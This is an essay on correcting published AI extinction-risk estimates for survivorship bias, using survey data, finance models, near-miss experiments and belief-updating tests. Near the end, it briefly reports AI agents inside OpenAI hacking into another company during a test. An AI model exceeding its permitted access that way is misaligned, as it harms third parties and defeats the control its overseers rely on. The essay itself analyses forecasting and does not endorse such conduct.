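Researchers who follow people until they die have to decide whom to include in their averages, a problem statisticians call truncation by death. A living person who misses an interview has a memory that could have been tested, but a dead person does not. *Methods for handling missing data in cohort studies where outcomes are truncated*, a Cambridge dissertation, warns that an analysis that ignores this difference relies partly on results after death that "fundamentally do not exist". Such an analysis is called immortal cohort inference.

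Suppose 100 people take a memory test at the age of 70. Half score 80 and half score 60. Over the next ten years, 30 of the weaker group die, and nobody's memory changes. Their average can then follow three different paths:

| People included | Average at 70 | Average at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100, as if nobody had died | 70 | 70 |
| Everyone alive at each date | 70 | 74.3 |
| Only those who reach 80 | 74.3 | 74.3 |

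The average among the living rises by 4.3 points even though nobody has improved. *Longitudinal Data with Follow-up Truncated by Death* (Kurland, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) describes such averages as a series of snapshots, distinct from the paths of individuals, and advises researchers to choose a method that fits their question. A clinic planning for its 80-year-old patients needs the snapshot at 80, while a doctor who wants to know whether people's memories decline should follow the same people throughout.

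The same choice explains why the two averages in the 1,000 worlds differ. The average is 20% across all worlds that had forecasters on the day of the test, but 15.2% when only the final survivors are traced back. A historian of p(doom) can only trace back, because all her records come from a world that has lasted until her own time.

A statistician has to invent a memory score at age 80 for someone who died before then. After extinction, the correct value for the missing credence is 100%, but nobody knows how many histories should receive it.

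### One panel and one history

In the health survey, the interviewers outlived the 183 people who died and still had their answers. In finance, the United States avoided many disasters that struck other countries, and economists could read about them in those countries' records. Both methods compare survivors with lost cases, and both need someone to survive and keep the records.

Data from other countries also add less information about how often crashes happen when markets crash together. If every market always crashed at the same time, 55 countries would provide little more information than one. In a second version of their model, van Binsbergen and colleagues allow for periods of worldwide danger, during which every country's yearly chance of a crash rises by about 39 percentage points. In a third version, the size of this rise can change once during the century. They estimate a rise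 of about 25 points before the change, which most likely came in 2008, and about 80 points after it.

Some disasters are missing from all 55 records. Van Binsbergen and colleagues mention that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended peacefully and did no economic damage. If it had ended in a nuclear war that destroyed every stock market, their study might not exist. Comparing the United States with other countries cannot correct for that possibility, because the crisis ended peacefully for all of them. Li and Xu's appeal to the history of world markets has the same limit.

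Extinction removes every forecaster at once, along with anyone who could have compared their answers. It therefore selects between whole histories rather than between forecasters within one. A survey of a thousand forecasters may show that the pessimists differ from the optimists, but they all belong to the same history, so surveying another thousand would not reveal how many histories have ended.

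Suppose a group's p(doom) falls from 20% to 10% over ten years. Survival explains the whole fall if the group correctly put the chance of extinction during those years at 11.1%. But the estimate could also have fallen because of good news about AI safety, during years with no extinction risk. The two recorded figures can't distinguish these explanations. Notes on the forecasters' reasons might show which danger they believed in, but not whether they were right.

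The investor in van Binsbergen and colleagues' paper could learn α and β from crashes in other countries. A p(doom) forecaster would need records from other civilizations that had built advanced AI, including those the AI destroyed. Without such records, she has to choose α and β by judgment, and her choice largely determines how much ten safe years should lower her estimate of the hazard.

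## How to read a decline in recorded AI risk estimates

Most published AI risk estimates that can be compared over time rose or stayed about level between 2022 and 2026. Survival by itself lowers an estimate, so if it had any effect in those years, something else raised the estimates by at least as much. Most of the apparent declines come from comparing answers to different questions. Anyone who later wants to explain a real decline will have to separate the effects of survival, other influences on the estimates, and changes in the question.

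### What the records show

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. One question is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% in 2022. In October 2023 it was still 5%, with a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In December 2024 the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

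The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed, since the mean rose by only about an eighth. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. Across three versions of the 2024 question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

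The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions. In its 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. The AI experts gave 12% and 3%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* In the Institute's 2026 panel, the median superforecaster gave a 2.4% chance of catastrophe, almost the same as in 2022.

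The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* puts experts' 2026 median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Both are lower than the 12% from 2022, but that figure came from a different group of experts and did not assume any particular speed of progress.

Metaculus offers only scattered readings, and its users' estimate of a 1% chance of human extinction before 2100 is too coarse to show the effect of survival. If users spread that 1% evenly over the rest of the century, ten years without extinction would lower it to about 0.87%, which the site would still display as 1%.

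The forecast on another Metaculus question can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* asks whether AI will be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs, and users put the probability at 35% in October 2024. Suppose the total risk is 10%, with 3.5 points from AI and the rest from pandemics and wars. If the risk from pandemics and wars halves, AI's share rises to 52%, although AI is no more dangerous than before.

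Some people have publicly raised their estimates. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in December 2023 that his p(doom) was over 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. Carlsmith first put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% but soon decided this was too low. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives his later figure as over 10%.

A blogger who had published a p(doom) of 3.38% in 2025 raised it to 17.42% about a year later. Both times, the blogger took eleven claims that an optimist might make and multiplied the probabilities that they are false, which gave 37.5% in 2025 and 42.22% in 2026. In 2025 the blogger then cut the result more than tenfold to allow for other considerations. In 2026 the blogger decided that most of those cuts had been a mistake and dropped them. With the same proportional discount as in 2025, the new evidence would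 have raised the final figure only to about 3.8%.

### How to calculate the part that survival explains

When one of these estimates falls, a reader first needs to know whether the old and new figures refer to the same claim and deadline, and how much of each refers to extinction, since people can survive the other outcomes. The reader also needs the forecaster's own estimate of the hazard between the two dates, because the fall depends on how much danger she thought she was living through.

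The formula derived earlier implies that a forecaster with a p(doom) of 20% and a hazard of 0.5% a year should lower her estimate by 0.4 percentage points after a safe year. If her estimate has dropped to 15% instead, survival explains 0.4 points of the drop, and the other 4.6 need another cause. If she still says 20%, something else has raised her estimate by 0.4 points, offsetting the effect of survival.

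The survey of AI researchers shows how to estimate the effect of survival when nobody has stated a hazard. In 2023 the respondents gave a 10% chance that by 2027 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. If all the danger comes from such machines and takes effect as soon as they exist, a tenth of the 16.2% mean, or 1.6 points, falls in roughly the first four years, and about 0.45 points of that falls in the fourteen months between the two surveys. Surviving those months should then have lowered the mean by about 0.4 points, or by less if some of the danger is a loss of power that leaves people alive.

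The mean actually rose by 2.1 points. Whatever raised it had to account for as much as 2.5 points, and changes in who answered could have contributed. The researchers had also come to expect powerful AI sooner. According to Portfolio, the date by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2047 to 2042 between the two surveys.

In the Institute's surveys, the experts' estimate of catastrophe risk appears to fall from 12% to either 10% or 2%. Most such catastrophes would leave survivors, so survivorship can lower only the extinction part of the estimate, which was 3% in 2022. If that risk were spread evenly to 2100, surviving four years would lower the estimate by about 0.15 percentage points. Even if the experts had expected a quarter of that risk to fall in those four years, survival would explain a drop of only about 0.7 points.

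The wording of the questions explains much more. An expert might estimate the risk at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and think the two equally likely. Her overall estimate would then be 6%. Three surveys could record 2%, 6% and 10% for her without any change in her views.

### Forecasters who expect the danger soon

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk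 at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

Survival should lower these estimates much faster than the panel's. The table assumes that each forecaster spreads the risk evenly up to the stated deadline, that survival is the only news, and that the deadline stays fixed. For the expert panel, it uses the part of the risk that the median expert expects by 2030, which is 0.08 percentage points for slow progress and 1 point for rapid progress. It counts the panel's catastrophes as killing everyone, so it overstates the fall in the panel's two rows.

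| Forecast made in 2026 | After one safe year | After three safe years |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, slow progress: 2% by 2100 | 1.98% | 1.95% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress: 10% by 2100 | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| 10% within ten years | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| 70% within three years | 60.9% | 0% |

If Williams says 61% in September 2027, he will, on these assumptions, be keeping to his original view, though critics may say that he has begun to back down. If he still says 70% for the same deadline, he must have had bad news during the year, because survival alone would have lowered his estimate by nine points. The news would have to be 1.5 times as likely in histories that end by the deadline as in those that don't.

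He might also say 70% again but mean the three years from 2027, which is a new question whose answer need not be lower. If Hinton says 10% again in 2030, his estimate will cover the years to 2040 instead of 2036.

Small differences in reporting can change the calculation. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's horizon as the next decade, but the summary at the top of the article gives it as "this decade". A historian who relied on the summary would expect his 10% estimate to reach zero by the start of 2030. If the horizon were the full ten years, survival alone would lower the estimate only to about 6.9% by then.

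Other forecasts give too little information for any calculation. According to *Will AI kill us all*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In 2023 Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His newer statement sounds more urgent, but it includes no number to compare with the earlier estimate.

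A Metaculus forecast implies a decline steeper than the panel's but slower than the one for Williams. One member of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) read the site as giving AI a 5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, with half of all catastrophes coming by 2035. If the same timing applies to AI, reaching 2035 without a catastrophe should roughly halve the estimate, to 2.6%. Selection would cause almost none of that fall, since most people would probably survive such a catastrophe.

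### When the people or the method change

A group's average estimate can fall even if no member changes their mind. Suppose half of a panel of 100 put the risk at 5% and the other half put it at 25%, so the mean is 15%. If 20 of those who said 25% stop answering, the mean drops to 12.5%. Survival would produce the same fall if the panel had put the chance of extinction between the two surveys at 2.9%.

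This problem could affect the survey of researchers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, but the group answering them changed. It grew from about 700 people in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023, drawn from six conferences and journals instead of two. In the 2024 round, one in ten people invited replied. The organisers think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to. If the more worried researchers move to these companies, the recorded average will fall as they leave the sample.

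Who is surveyed can affect the mean estimate far more than a year's news. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question that AI researchers had been asked and got a mean of 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had also added the condition that AI development would go unimpeded.

Following the same people over time removes this cause. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* compares the first and eighth rounds of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel using only participants who answered both. Asked how important a technology AI would turn out to be, 38% of the experts in this group considered "technology of the century" the most likely answer in the first round, and 53% did in the eighth. New members cannot have caused that change, though members may still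 have influenced one another.

Tracking one person's estimates over time doesn't rule out a change of method. Carlsmith had given a 65% chance that advanced AI systems pursuing their own goals would arrive by 2070. His 5% estimate implied that, if they did, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be fine. When he imagined actually facing such systems, he expected to be more frightened than that. He raised his estimate because he noticed that his numbers did not fit together, without learning anything new about AI.

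The blogger's revision also had more to do with method than with evidence. One of the discounts the blogger dropped was based on the failure of all earlier predictions of doom. The blogger now rejects that argument, partly by appealing to the strongest form of the anthropic shadow, and partly because religious prophecies are a poor guide to scientists' warnings about their own field.

In both cases, a reader who saw only the two numbers would have inferred alarming news, but the published reasons show what happened. A falling estimate needs the same scrutiny. A forecaster may lower her figure because she adopted a new formula or started giving more weight to a cautious colleague.

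### Estimates that should rise before they fall

Some forecasters should expect their estimates to rise for years and then decline. Carlsmith gives two examples from the researcher Katja Grace. In the first, a person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be large enough to kill her, so her credence that she will die is 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign saying so after one mile. She therefore has an 80% chance of seeing no sign, in which case her credence in dying will rise to 10%, although she will probably survive.

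In the other example, someone plans a long drive at three o'clock, but there is a 10% chance the trip will be cancelled. Her credence that she will have an accident today rises slightly as three o'clock approaches and nobody cancels. It then falls as she drives, because less of the journey remains.

Carlsmith thinks a person who considers advanced AI likely, but gives it only a small chance of killing everyone, may be in a similar position. Her estimate should rise as it becomes clearer that the technology is coming, and fall after she has lived with it for a while. He points out that this pattern holds only if she cannot tell in advance how dangerous the technology will be. If reliable tests can show her, her estimate may start to fall much earlier.

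Under this pattern, the approach of AI can explain only a limited rise in an estimate. On Carlsmith's original figures, becoming certain that the advanced systems would arrive by 2070 would have raised his estimate from 5% to 7.7% (5% divided by his 65% probability of arrival). That doesn't account for his later estimate of over 10%, for which he had a further reason.

If a forecaster believes that dangerous AI systems do not exist yet, she has assigned almost no risk of extinction to the time since her last estimate, so survival cannot have lowered her figure by much. A fall at that stage should have another reason, such as slower progress or better methods of control. After the systems arrive, survival can explain much more of a fall, provided that she still thinks they can cause extinction.

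### Evidence that people can live to record

Forecasters also predict smaller accidents, and those predictions can help explain a change in p(doom). In the Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035.

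An expert who holds the median view therefore puts roughly 31% on such an event by 2035. If 2035 passes without one, her estimate for 2050 should drop from 62% to about 45%. People will be alive to record the answer either way, so selection hardly affects this forecast. If her p(doom) falls over the same years, she can cite the lack of accidents as part of the reason. If accidents have been more frequent than she predicted and her p(doom) has still fallen, she needs to explain why.

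An accident can also make a forecaster more optimistic. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company during a test. The blogger became more worried overall that year, but more hopeful that danger might appear gradually and leave time to respond, because companies and governments had reacted to the incidents.

How much such an incident should change someone's p(doom) depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose a forecaster's p(doom) is 20%, and she had thought such an incident 90% likely by now in histories that end in extinction and 60% likely in the others. After the incident, her p(doom) should rise to 0.18/0.66, or 27.3%. If she had thought it 90% likely in both, her p(doom) should stay at 20%, even if the headlines are frightening.

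Public mood can change without anyone making this calculation. According to a Bloomberg analysis carried by the Greek site Insider.gr, the people who predicted disaster seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, and then their fears entered public consciousness within about two months. Some of this was a response to real evidence. But if estimates rise during an alarming autumn and fall back over a quiet year, the decline may only mean that people are less frightened. The best way to find out is to ask the same people for their reasons both when estimates are high and after they fall.

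### Reassurance from a narrow escape

Survival can also lower estimates more than it should. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) by asking people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. People judged the manager much the same after a lucky escape as after a success.

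In another experiment, people controlled a rover on Mars and had to choose between driving through bad weather and stopping to wait. Some learned that the rover had come through similar conditions before without damage. They were more willing to drive on than the others, although both groups were given the same odds of failure.

The stated odds matter because a safe record is evidence of lower risk when the hazard is unknown. But if engineers have tested the rover a thousand times in such weather and found a failure rate of 10%, three more safe drives should lower the estimate only to 9.97%. Anyone who feels much safer after those three drives is overreacting to the good outcomes.

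In later work with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that how people respond to a narrow escape depends on what it brings to mind. People who think of it as a disaster that did not happen tend to take more risks afterwards, but they tend to become more careful if the details remind them how nearly it did happen.

Experiments of this kind don't measure how AI forecasters respond to surviving another year, but they do give a reason to look closely at a fall larger than the forecaster's own estimate of the yearly hazard can explain. Suppose a forecaster put the risk of extinction at 20% in 2026, was confident that the hazard was 0.5% a year, and put the risk at 10% in 2031. Five safe years should have lowered her estimate by only about two points. If she has no good news to account for the other eight, complacency is a plausible explanation.

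### Comparing movement with uncertainty

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a more formal test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). It compares how much a person's credence moves with how much her uncertainty falls. The movement is the sum of the squared changes in her credence. Her uncertainty at credence p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

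For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Let X be her credence today and Y her credence at the next date. The no-drift rule says that E[Y] = X, so

E[(Y − X)²] = E[Y²] − X²

The expected reduction in uncertainty is

X(1 − X) − E[Y(1 − Y)] = E[Y²] − X²

The two right-hand sides are the same, and adding up the steps extends the result to a whole series. People are probably overreacting to news if their credences swing back and forth while they remain as uncertain as before, and have probably been underreacting if they become nearly certain after their credences have hardly moved.

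The proof uses the no-drift rule, which fails in the survivors' record. Suppose a forecaster at 20% learns in one step that humanity is safe, so her credence falls from 0.2 to 0. Her movement, which is the squared change, is 0.04, but her uncertainty drops from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to zero. In histories that end in extinction, her credence should have gone from 0.2 to 1, a movement of 0.64. The average movement over all histories is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which matches the reduction in uncertainty. A researcher who sees only survivors will find a quarter of the expected movement and may conclude that sound forecasters are underreacting.

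The size and even the direction of the error depend on how the news arrives and on the starting estimate. If the credence starts at p and moves in very small steps until the answer is known, the average movement among survivors is p(2 − p)/3.

| Starting credence | How the answer arrives | Survivors' average movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | In one step | 0.04 | 0.16 |
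| 20% | In many small steps | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 80% | In one step | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 80% | In many small steps | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Survivors who started at 20% seem to have moved too little, and those who started at 80% too much. At 50%, neither error occurs for either kind of news, so the test happens to work.

The error is greatest when the estimate is low and survival is the only news. Suppose the forecaster spreads her 20% evenly over ten years and records her estimate each year. It falls by about two points a year until it reaches zero. The ten squared changes total only 0.004, one fortieth of the uncertainty she has lost. Judged by the test, she seems to have become certain for no reason, although every estimate she recorded was correct.

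A researcher can correct the test for a single year if the forecaster recorded her hazard. With a p(doom) of 20% and a hazard of 2%, a safe year produces a movement of 0.0003 and reduces uncertainty by 0.0101. When the 2% of histories that end are included, the expected movement and the expected reduction are both 0.0131. But the correction relies on the forecaster's own hazard, so the test cannot show whether that hazard was too high or too low.

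The unrepaired test works well on forecasts of smaller accidents, because someone will be there to record the outcome whether or not the accident happens. The test applies only to averages over many forecasts. The blogger's rise from 3.38% to 17.42% increased the blogger's uncertainty, so in a large sample it would count as evidence of overreaction. On its own it shows little, since a rational forecaster at 3.38% can have up to a 19% chance of reaching 17.42% at some point.

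### Which uses of the record need a correction

A forecaster who has updated properly can use her present estimate as it stands. If a safe year has taken her from 20% to 19.6%, the new figure already accounts for her survival. Adding back 0.4 points to make up for the histories that ended in extinction would discard that evidence. If she finds complacency or a faulty method behind the estimate, she should correct for it, as with any other forecast.

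Judging an earlier forecaster is different, because the critic knows something the forecaster could not have known. The fair comparison is between her later estimate and the one she planned to hold if she survived. If she planned to lower her estimate from 70% to 61% after one safe year, doing so is not a retraction. If all three years pass safely, her 70% estimate should lose credibility, because it implied only a 30% chance of that outcome. But if Williams's condition fails because governments regulate AI or companies slow down together, his 70% forecast has not been tested.

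Extrapolating a decline can also lead a government to plan for too little risk. If p(doom) is 20% in 2026 and the hazard is 0.5% a year, survivors should expect to be at 15.9% in 2036. A government deciding in 2026 should still plan for 20%, because the lower figure applies only to histories that reach 2036. The other 4.9% of histories will have ended by then, and the government has to plan for those too.

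The correction is largest when people ask whether a past gamble was reasonable. Suppose a company runs a new kind of AI system. It thinks the system is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 10% chance of extinction on each run, so it puts the risk of the first run at 5%. If nothing happens, survivors should estimate that the run had carried a 4.7% risk. They would be wrong to say that it was safe and therefore a good decision.

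Before the first run, the chance that running the system twenty times causes extinction is 44%. People who survive all twenty runs should estimate the risk of each run at only 1.1%, and they may find it hard to see why anyone objected. That estimate is the right one for deciding whether to run the system again. But to judge the decision to begin, they need the company's estimate at the time, which was 5%, and what the company stood to gain.
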